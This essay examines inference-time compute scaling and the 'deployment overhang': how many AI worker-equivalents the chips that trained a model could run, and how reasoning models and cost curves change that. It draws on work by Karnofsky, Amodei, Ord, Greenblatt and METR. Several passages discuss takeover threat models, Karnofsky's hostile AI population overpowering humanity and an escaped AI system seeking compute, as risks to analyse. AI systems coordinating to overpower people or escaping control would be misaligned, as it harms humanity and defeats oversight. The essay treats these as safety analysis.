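# Inference-time compute scaling and the deployment overhang

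## What is a deployment overhang, and what did reasoning models change?

A deployment overhang is the amount of AI work that becomes available as soon as a new model is ready, because the chips to run many copies of it already exist. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. According to the research group Epoch AI, companies typically train the most capable models on roughly tens of thousands of GPUs, a type of specialised chip, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies of the finished model.

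Each new human engineer takes some twenty years to raise and educate, and the thousandth costs about as much as the first. With an AI model, the most expensive step, training, happens only once. This is why some people worry, and others hope, that a sufficiently capable model would have sudden effects, since millions of these AI workers could exist within a week of the first.

Holden Karnofsky estimated the size of this overhang in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposed that the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, adapting both figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computation such a system might need. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing used for training could therefore run "several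 hundred million copies for about a year each", equal in number to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research how to use chips more efficiently. He wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by number alone if they were hostile and worked together.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, estimated a smaller population of faster workers. He expected that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He repeated this description in January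 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

A "copy" represents one person in Karnofsky's usage, but in Amodei's it would do the work of ten or a hundred people. A safer unit is the worker-equivalent, the computing capacity needed to do the work of one full-time person. Running a trained model is called "inference", and the computation it uses is called "inference compute".

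### Where the millions come from

A short derivation gives a figure of this size. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Let N be the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens in its training text. To write one token the model performs about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training costs about three times as much per token. The computer runs the text forward through the model, at 2N operations, and then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. The whole training run therefore costs about 6ND operations, and the number of tokens that the same computation could write is

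6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

Model size, N, cancels out because a bigger model needs more compute to train and to run in the same proportion. On this simple view, the size of the overhang depends on how much text the model learned from.

*Counting AGIs*, an essay that collects and extends such estimates, treats 100 days as a common length for a training run. If D is 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens, the chips could write 3 × 10¹³ tokens in those 100 days (8.64 million seconds), or about 3.5 million tokens a second. If a person's work amounts to one token a second, that is 3.5 million worker-equivalents. If the model needs 100 times as many tokens to do the same work, the figure falls to 35,000.

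Other estimates are consistent with this one after accounting for their different assumptions. According to *Counting AGIs*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reached almost the same flow for GPT-4, about 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each human-equivalent, that gave him 300,000 human-equivalents. He also expected the count to rise tenfold with each new generation of model, because he assumed that developers would increase the training text along with the parameters. Karnofsky's much larger population also reflects more training text. At one token a second, his 10¹⁶ seconds of running time correspond to more than 3 × 10¹⁵ training tokens, over 300 times the figure used above.

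The derivation assumes that the chips do as many useful operations per second when running the model as when training it. They usually do fewer, because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) assumes that chips running models achieve 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed. If training ran at 40% and inference at only 10%, every count above would fall to a quarter. Two other factors raise the counts. Chips work around the clock and people about eight hours a day, which *Counting AGIs* accounts for with a factor of three. A company also owns chips besides those in the training run. If it splits its computing evenly between training and inference, and stops training once the model is ready, it can run the model on twice as much computing as it used for training.

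These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the human rate. The table divides the same 3.5 million tokens a second by several estimates of that rate. The rows for typing, inner monologue, reading and Davidson's allowance come from *Counting AGIs*, and the other two come from Epoch AI's study.

| Basis for the rate | Tokens per second | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Typing speed | 1.16 | 3.0 million |
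| Inner monologue | 1.66 | 2.1 million |
| Reading speed | 5.28 | 660,000 |
| Speed of thought | 8.3 | 420,000 |
| Davidson's allowance for writing, thinking and speaking | 13.3 | 260,000 |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on an hour of a programmer's work | 28 to 280 | 12,500 to 125,000 |

Every row except the last is based on a guess about how much language passes through a person. The last row, for GPT-5, is based on tests by the research organisation METR, in which a model used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Measured use is the better basis because a token from a model may not do as much work as a token in a person's head. The multiplier of 100 in the derivation falls in the middle of METR's range.

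The estimated number of digital workers depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the token equivalent of human thought or the tokens GPT-5 consumes. For all the chips that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025, Epoch AI got 80 million digital workers with the first method and 2.4 to 24 million with the second. Its final estimate, which blended the two, was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The token counts from METR's tests may not apply to other work. For instance, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. All these figures apply only to tasks that the model can do.

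### What a reasoning model does

Karnofsky's calculation allots a fixed amount of compute to running each copy, however hard its work is. This was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, which began answering at once and used little more compute on a hard question than on an easy one unless the answer was longer. Users had found that asking a model to work step by step often improved the result, but the models had little training in reasoning this way at length.

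A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI announced its first, o1, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI said this taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first was failing. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, described o1 as fully applying the old step-by-step prompt, in training as well as in use.

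OpenAI's post included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used for answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. On an ordinary axis, the same line would flatten. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means log-linear returns, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of performance. In symbols, accuracy ≈ a + b log₂C, where C is the compute and b is the gain from one doubling. Five such gains require 32 times the original compute, and ten require about 1,000 times. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* because he saw many people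 getting excited through misreading results of this kind.

The second chart still mattered, because anyone with access to the finished model and enough chips could achieve the gains it showed. Until then, a company that wanted better answers had mostly needed a better model. Now it could also use inference scaling, which means raising performance by using more inference compute on each task. In OpenAI's charts, inference scaling even seems to require a smaller multiple of compute than training does for the same gain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

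The extra compute can be used in two ways. Serial scaling extends a single chain of work, in which each step builds on the last. Parallel scaling runs many attempts or agents at the same time.

OpenAI's post had examples of both. GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Compute per task alone cannot account for most of that jump, since o1 had also been through new training. The parallel results are easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, o1 reached 83%. When it drew 1,000 attempts and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%. Going from one attempt to 64 is six doublings and added nine percentage points, or 1.5 points per doubling. Going from 64 to 1,000 is about four doublings and added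 ten points, though the method of choosing an answer also changed.

A starker case comes from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where OpenAI tested a version of o1 trained further for programming. The model scored 213 points under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. That result depends on a verifier, a way to recognise a correct program among thousands of wrong ones, and much useful work has no verifier.

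Models routinely reason at length in 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by May, 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request for work estimated to take a person more than 30 minutes.

A reasoning model with the same number of parameters, N, as its predecessor still uses about 2N operations per token, whether the token belongs to the final answer or to intermediate reasoning, but it needs more tokens per task. A model that once answered a question in 300 tokens and now writes 30,000 uses about 100 times as much compute on it. The throughput in the derivation above therefore stays at 3.5 million tokens a second, but those tokens complete fewer tasks. Very long chains of reasoning do lower throughput somewhat, because the model must keep referring back to everything it has written so far, and the chips are again limited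 by memory speed.

### Smaller overhang, or a different one?

One answer is that reasoning models shrink the overhang. If the first model able to do a job must think at great length to do it, the chips that trained it can run far fewer AI workers at launch. Ord made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where a hundredfold increase in inference per task means the new model can do only 1% as many tasks at launch.

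The rival answer is that reasoning models create a new overhang. The owner of the chips can switch them at short notice from running thousands of workers to a single problem or purpose, without training anything. In the derivation, the chips together process about 12.6 billion tokens an hour. GPT-5 used at most a million tokens on a task that would take a programmer an hour, so the owner could use more than 12,000 times as many on a single question in an hour. Ord also wrote that increasing inference compute by a factor such as 100,000 might lift an existing model to the level of a new generation on a few important tasks.

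He added that many methods of the time hit plateaus, where more compute stopped improving the result. The unused inference budget is the gap between what is now spent on running a model per task and what would be worth spending. Its size depends on which tasks have curves that keep rising like the one in OpenAI's second chart, and how far they rise.

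## Do reasoning models leave fewer workers to run on the first day?

Toby Ord's argument for a smaller overhang, in his Forethought essay of February 2025, starts from a possible future in which most of the added compute goes into running models. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would stay near GPT-4's level or advance slowly. At the time, unnamed employees of the leading AI companies were telling reporters that much larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains, perhaps because good text was running out. Ord's later essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, defends a related claim.

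If the forecast is right, Ord's 1% figure follows, because a task that needs 100 times as much inference occupies the same chips for 100 times as long. Amodei's "millions" of instances would become tens of thousands.

Ord also argues that scaling inference reduces the profit from running the first human-level systems, because each tenfold increase in inference per task can raise the running cost by up to ten times. On the older view, these systems would cost much less to run than a person's wages, so their owner could keep reinvesting the large profits in renting chips to run more copies, but higher running costs leave less to reinvest. Ord thought there might even be an initial period in which a human-level system cost more than the equivalent human labour. Safety researchers could then study it, and world leaders could see it demonstrated, before it had large effects on society.

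He put numbers on this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute than the last. Suppose that a model needs two more such steps, or 10,000 times more compute, to transform society. If all of that comes from inference, an hour of work that would have cost $1 could instead cost $10,000. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to the system at $1 an hour, but very little might happen at first at $10,000. As the price fell, perhaps by half every few months, new groups of customers would join at each step, so the system would spread gradually, without a "cliff edge" on release day.

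Some uses would justify a very high price. Ord's example was a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence to the United Nations General Assembly, at a million dollars an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if prices fall about tenfold a year, anyone willing to pay $10,000 an hour can now study a system that will cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord replied that prices will eventually stop falling, possibly while the system is still too expensive for almost all tasks.

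A month before Ord's essay, Ryan Kidd reached a similar conclusion in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025). At its highest setting, o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, cost about $3,000 per task in ARC Prize's test. Based on this price, Kidd expected frontier models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. He argued that if the first human-level systems were as expensive as o3, Karnofsky's scenario of a hostile population of AI systems would be much less plausible. Kidd became less worried about AI systems that are dangerous because they are numerous or fast, and slightly more worried about systems that think better than people do.

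A factor of 1,000 would cut Karnofsky's 300 million copies running for a year to 300,000, which is still a very large organisation. Kidd noted that inference prices were falling about tenfold a year, a rate that would offset a thousandfold increase in three years. He did not derive the figure of 1,000, which is a rough judgement, and the only price he gave came from one set of puzzles at the most expensive setting.

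### How much training is extra inference worth?

Ord's comparison needs an exchange rate, because a company can reach the same ability by training more or by running the model for longer. He reported that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.5 to 1 of pre-training. His sources were a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on board games and a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. From this range he suggested a rule of thumb:

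effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. With a weight of 0.7, the four extra orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 of training. Ord's example uses the same starting figures and gives 10²⁷. Because the weight is below one, scaling inference is less efficient per task than scaling training. Matching a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 times more inference (10 to the power 1/0.7).

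As Ord warned, the rule should not be relied on too heavily. Both studies came out before o1, so neither could measure models trained, as o1 was, to reason at length. The rate also varies by task. Extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, or when the task would take people a long time and methodical thought.

The rate also gets worse as inference compute increases. In a comment under Kidd's post, the writer Gwern, drawing on Jones's curves, compared inference-time search to a stimulant because it raises the score immediately but soon stops helping. After that, better results require a smarter model. A single number such as 0.7 can therefore describe only the part of the curve before it flattens.

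### What Ord changed in October

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group, published a revised version of the essay in October 2025 as Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord kept his claims that 100 times more inference means 1% as many tasks on the first day, and that human-level systems might at first cost more than human labour. He also made it clearer that the 1% is relative to "an equally powerful pre-trained model".

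In the second version, Ord softened much of what surrounded these claims. He wrote that ten times more inference "can" match 3 to 10 times more pre-training, where before he had written that it "often" did, and added that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He removed the 0.7 formula and the reference to Jones. He now described inference scaling as complicating the practice of regulating models by their training compute, rather than threatening to break it, and argued that the most capable models would probably still be those with the most training. He also raised the level at which he imagined pre-training stalling from GPT-4 to about GPT-5.

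The revised report says that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of stolen or openly published models. Ord's reason, which also applies to the overhang, is that a thief who wants a few excellent answers, perhaps about a biological weapon, does not need to run the model at scale and can use a lot of inference on each one. The 1% figure describes an owner with many tasks, so it gives little reassurance about someone with only a few.

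The levelling-off also weakens the 1% argument in one respect. If extra inference stops helping after a factor of 1,000, nobody has a reason to use more, so the same ceiling that limits the new capability also limits the loss of workers.

### Testing the 1% figure

The 1% figure does not account for the higher cost of running a larger model, and models with more pre-training are usually larger. The calculation below uses Ord's numbers but is not his.

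By the 0.7 rule, 100 times more inference compute is equivalent to about 25 times more training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The standard way to use that training compute efficiently is to increase the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D, by the same factor. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so each must grow by a factor of √25, or 5. The compute needed to write a token is proportional to N, so it also grows by a factor of 5. If the larger model uses as many tokens per task as the original, each worker-equivalent needs 5 times as much compute.

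Suppose a company's chips could run W workers with the original model. At the higher level of ability, the same chips could run W/5 workers if the company trained the larger model, but only W/100 if it scaled inference, which is 5% as many.

The gap is much wider if the company also expands its fleet for the larger training run. To finish a run 25 times bigger in the same time, it needs about 25 times the chips. Once training ends, those chips can run 25 × W/5 = 5W workers, which is 500 times as many as a company would have if it kept its original fleet and scaled inference instead. The fivefold increase over W agrees with the earlier result that the overhang grows with the training text, which has also grown 5 times.

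The table repeats the calculation across Ord's range of exchange rates. The last two columns show the number of workers on the inference route as a share of the number on the training route.

| Training value of ten times more inference | Training value of 100 times more inference | Growth in parameters | Workers left, same fleet | Workers left, if the fleet grows only with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
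| 3.2 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 times (the 0.7 rule) | 25 times | 5 times | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10 times | 10% | 0.1% |

The same-fleet column is the better guide to how reasoning affects the overhang. The 500-fold difference comes mostly from buying chips, and companies that scale inference buy chips too. Ord thought the leading companies might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres able to serve GPT-4. The 500-fold difference would apply if a company with a small fleet used long reasoning to match a rival that had built its fleet for a giant training run.

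Ord gives the figure needed for this correction in his appendix, where he notes that ten times more training compute raises the cost of deployment by half an order of magnitude. But he does not subtract that increase in the footnote to his 1% claim. There he says only that the systems could be treated as slower instead of fewer, and he left the footnote unchanged in the revised version. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he mentioned that larger models cost more per use, then estimated that replacing each tenfold increase in training with inference makes every use 10 times more expensive. This is close to the corrected figure of about 8.5, which is the 27 times more inference required divided by the 3.2 times higher cost per token of the larger model.

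The same method gives about $5,200 an hour for the system that Ord priced at $10,000, but the estimate ranges from $100 at the most favourable exchange rate to $1 million at the least favourable. At the middle rate, the system would need about 500,000 times more inference than the original model. That is far beyond the few orders of magnitude after which Ord said gains often level off. His example shows the direction of the effect, but a company might be unable to reach that level of ability through inference, however much it spent.

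The difference also depends on whether the extra training compute goes into text or parameters. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If all the extra compute went into text, the cost per token would not rise and Ord's 1% would be exactly right. If good text has run out, as his forecast supposes, the extra compute must go mainly into parameters. A model 25 times larger costs 25 times more to run, so the inference route would then leave at least a quarter as many workers. The shortage of text that leads Ord to expect inference scaling is therefore also a reason to expect a smaller difference between the routes.

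Not every task needs 100 times more inference. As Ord pointed out, a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy question. If one task in ten needs the hundredfold increase, the average compute per task rises to 10.9 times the normal amount, and the same chips can still serve 9% as many tasks. The larger pre-trained model uses 5 times the normal amount on every task, so the chips could serve 20% as many. If only one task in 25 needs the increase, the two approaches serve about the same number of tasks. A company that trained the larger model could serve more tasks by sending the easy ones to an older, smaller model, but it would then also be matching compute to the task.

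The reasoning model's first day would also come sooner than the larger model's. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that compute for pre-training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a training run 25 times larger would come two years later, or later still at the slower pace that Ord thought had set in. Inference scaling therefore offers a small number of the new workers now instead of a larger number in two years. By then the company may have more chips and cheaper inference, so the larger model would add less than the simple comparison suggests.

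### Fewer workers or slower ones?

In a footnote, Ord treats a hundredfold slowdown as roughly equivalent to a hundredfold fall in the number of workers, because both result in the same human-equivalent work per day. Dividing Amodei's speed estimate by 100 gives a range from a tenth of human speed to human speed, so Ord concludes that such systems might be slower than people.

A reader of Zoellner's post *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* assumed a faster rate, with large models writing about 100 tokens a second around the clock. That is 300 times the daily output of a person who works eight hours at one token a second. A model that reasons for 100 times longer would therefore still do three times as much work in a day as a person, and it would do less only if it reasoned for more than 300 times longer. The reader also expected that a model able to solve a hard problem at all would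 probably solve it quickly.

The weak point is the assumption that a person works at one token a second. On work that takes a programmer an hour, GPT-5 used so many tokens in METR's tests that writing them at 100 tokens a second would take from 17 minutes to nearly three hours. These times are upper limits, because some of the tokens may be text that the model only read, which takes much less time. Even so, they suggest that some reasoning models have already used up much of the 300-fold advantage.

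Only serial scaling slows a worker down. If the extra compute goes into 100 attempts at the same time, the answer arrives about as soon as a single attempt would, but each worker needs more chips, so fewer can run at once. The company can therefore choose between fewer workers and slower ones, at least for tasks that divide into parallel attempts. Even if a small group of fast workers and a large group of slow ones finish the same amount of work in a month, only the fast group can respond to events within the hour.

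### Are copies the right thing to count?

One reader replied to Kidd that running a huge number of AI copies in parallel is a way of scaling inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI systems in use, also includes repeated sampling and larger ensembles of models in its definition of inference scaling, along with longer reasoning. If this is right, Kidd contrasted inference scaling with an example of it.

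If 100 copies of a model each attempt the same proof and another copy picks the best attempt, you could count them as 101 workers or as one worker using 101 times the compute. The chips perform the same operations either way. Karnofsky's hostile population is likewise one very large use of inference compute for a single purpose. The same reader thought Kidd was in effect replacing a very large group of typical humans with a few "ponderous geniuses", and doubted that either analogy would hold up well in practice.

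Counting completed work is safer than counting workers. In the earlier derivation, the chips generate 3.5 million tokens a second however the owner divides those tokens among workers. If the model can already do a task with ordinary inference, the owner loses nothing, because the ordinary setting is still available. If a task needs 100 times more inference, the chips complete only 1% as many of those tasks as ordinary ones, but without the extra inference they would complete none. The option to use more inference can therefore increase the work a given model can do on given chips, but can't reduce it.

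Ord's argument still holds after this change, but in a narrower form. Long reasoning reduces the number of workers only relative to a different model that has the same new ability without it. On the same chips, that reduction is about 20-fold at the middle exchange rate. Abilities that depend on heavy inference will at first be available only in small quantities. This supports his expectation that the first human-level systems would be scarce, but gives less support to Kidd's reassurance about numbers, because all the work the model can do with little inference is still available in bulk on the first day.

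Scarcity also depends on who owns the chips. Another reader told Kidd that a leading company could switch its compute from development to inference and still run many very fast AI systems. A terrorist group or an escaped AI system might not have enough chips to do this, but the reader had always worried more about the companies and major governments that have them.

Even counting completed tasks gives every task equal value. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response to Ord, suggests that logarithmic returns probably make inference scaling unimportant for widespread use. It adds that this would be wrong if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, and expresses uncertainty about whether it could. With log-linear returns, the $100,000 query buys about ten more doublings of compute than the $100 query, and so ten equal gains in performance.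 The same money would pay for 1,000 of the $100 queries, which are the better purchase unless the tenth gain produces something that no number of cheaper answers could replace.

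## Does an AI's work cost more than a person's when it first becomes possible?

Ord's case for fewer workers assumes that new kinds of work will be expensive when AI systems first become able to do them. He looked for evidence of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR had found that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete was growing exponentially, and Ord asked whether the cost of completing those tasks was growing even faster.

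METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Ord divided the cost of running a model on a task at its horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model with a two-hour horizon uses $60 of compute on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $30, however long the model takes. You can compare that figure directly with a programmer's wage.

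If horizons and total costs both triple every year, the hourly cost of an AI's work stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, AI becomes less and less competitive with human labour on the longest tasks it can do. Ord compared this possibility to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

### Sweet spots and saturation points

METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total bills can include a lot of spending that achieved nothing. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon against the cost per task on logarithmic axes. The human line rises steadily, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises and then flattens.

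On a chart like this, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line of slope 1. For each model, Ord drew the line of slope 1 that just touches the curve. He called the point of contact, where the model's hourly cost is lowest, the sweet spot. The average return per dollar peaks there. Ord also described it as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, but the return on each extra dollar begins to fall somewhat earlier.

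Ord's saturation point marks the start of the plateau. He placed it where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledged that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary. The table gives the hourly costs he read from the chart.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmer | Best rate | $120 |
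| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

All the models cost less than a person at the task lengths where they are most cost-effective. Near the limit of their ability, the OpenAI models cost as much as a person or more. GPT-5's hourly rates imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

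These figures leave out the cost of failure, and at a 50% time horizon half of the attempts fail. METR's July review of ways to measure ability (2026) describes a correction by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, the cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. For GPT-5's two-hour tasks, the cost-of-pass is $480, or $240 for each hour of human work, which is twice the programmer's rate. The calculation assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success and that recognising a failure costs nothing.

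Failures can raise the cost much faster beyond the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's chance of success halved with every two hours of work, it would succeed on an eight-hour task about once in 16 attempts. Even if each attempt still cost $120 an hour, each hour of successful work would cost $1,920. Halving the price of compute would halve that cost, but so would extending the horizon from two hours to about 2.7.

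Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use of AI agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend, because models would first reach a given horizon at a price too high for most buyers.

Ord also listed several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or fitted a trend line. Some models gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, which made it hard to locate the start of the plateau. METR's prices for the OpenAI reasoning models also appeared to be estimates based on o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, supported his suspicion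 by putting those models closer to the others. If GPT-5 cost a third as much, its two-hour tasks would cost $40 an hour, well below the human rate. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several generations of successors.

### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the cost per task can rise for two reasons. The model may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI labour less competitive, and Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for that case, which is narrower than its usual meaning.

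Suppose a programmer charges $120 an hour and a model can complete a one-hour task for $6.

| Case | Task length | Model's cost | Person's cost | Model's share | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% | $6 |
| Better model on a larger task | 8 hours | $48 | $960 | 5% | $6 |
| Original model with more compute | 2 hours | $48 | $240 | 20% | $24 |

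The cost per task rises eightfold whether the company builds the better model or gives the original one more compute. With the better model, each hour of human work takes as much compute as before, so chips that could run 1,000 worker-equivalents can still run 1,000. If the company gives the original model more compute, the same chips can run only 250. You therefore can't work out the size of the overhang from the eightfold rise without knowing how much longer the tasks have become. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the tokens a task needs rise with the time it takes a person, which is compatible with the AI's cost staying a constant share of the person's.

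Greenblatt presented the argument as a frontier, the longest time horizon a model can reach at each budget. On logarithmic axes, the human frontier is a straight line by definition, because twice the budget pays for a task twice as long. He expected a model's frontier to run roughly parallel to the human one for short tasks, then level off as each further gain in length required more compute. A more capable model would shift the line somewhat towards lower cost and keep it straight for longer tasks.

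The two causes are worth separating because only one kind of gain can continue indefinitely. If each new model completes longer tasks at 5% of the human cost, the next model can do the same. If the gain comes from raising spending from 5% to 100% of the human cost, the developer can do that only once, because beyond that point people are cheaper. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind. His likely exceptions included the AI results at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought came partly from productive use of much more compute relative to the human cost.

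Greenblatt's charts use data he made up to illustrate the argument, so they show what each kind of progress would look like but provide no evidence about which kind occurred.

His distinction also does not refute Ord's hourly figures, because Ord had already divided by human task length. An hourly cost of $13 is 11% of a $120 hourly wage. The distinction does rule out drawing conclusions from total cost alone, such as from Ord's observation that tokens generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold over seven years.

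The remaining disagreement is whether the share rises from one generation of models to the next. Ord's chart shows it rising steeply along the curve of a single model. Between GPT-5's two points, each doubling of task length multiplied the cost by almost ten. Greenblatt expected something similar beyond the straight part of the frontier, and gave the example of an eightfold increase in compute for each doubling on work that is easy to check. Testing whether newer models depend on a larger share would require comparing how far successive models get at a fixed share, but Ord's scatter plots compare models at their own sweet spots and saturation points.

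One reply to Greenblatt is that the straight part of the cost curve may be shorter in ordinary jobs than in tests. A senior engineer on a four-hour task spends much of the time working out what the task is, using knowledge of the code, users and organisation. A model without that knowledge tries more wrong approaches, so its costs may grow faster than the length of the task. This effect would not show up in benchmarks that give precise instructions.

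### Costs in 2026

In July 2026, METR directly compared the cost of AI agents and people on work at the edge of what models can do. It introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem (METR, 2026). The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record without human help,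 with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. At METR's human rate, those budgets correspond to speedups of about 1.3% and 0.9%. Opus 4.8 finished its run at about 1.5%, so most of its gain came before that horizon and further spending added little. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again.

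The flattening curves support Ord, because after a few thousand dollars people became the cheaper way to make further progress. The difference between model generations supports Greenblatt. At the expenditure horizon, where an agent costs exactly as much as a person, the newer models achieved about 1% and the older ones achieved nothing, so spending a larger share of the human cost cannot explain the improvement. METR's review of metrics also reports some reason to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any price.

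The dollar figures are sensitive to assumptions. If people can achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. GPU experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. At those proportions, only about $330 to $990 of the $3,300 would have gone to running the model. METR left GPU costs out of the human cost because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on all their records together. It did not expect cheaper experiments to change the horizon much, since the agents had already found most of what they were going to find.

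Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test omitted Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task. If that holds more widely, the frontier has moved towards greater ability and lower cost.

On more routine work, AI costs in 2026 are mostly small compared with professional wages. The studies that report these costs did not pay people to do the same tasks, so the wage comparisons below are rough calculations using Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

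*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measured the cost of long AI research and development tasks in June and July. A run cost an average of $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and $89.90 with Opus 4.7, enough to pay a programmer for 8 and 45 minutes, respectively. The headline scores took the best of three runs, which raises the costs to about $50 and $270. If a person needs an eight-hour day for the same task, those costs are 5% and 28% of a programmer's pay for the day. Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, so the slightly higher score cost more than five times as much.

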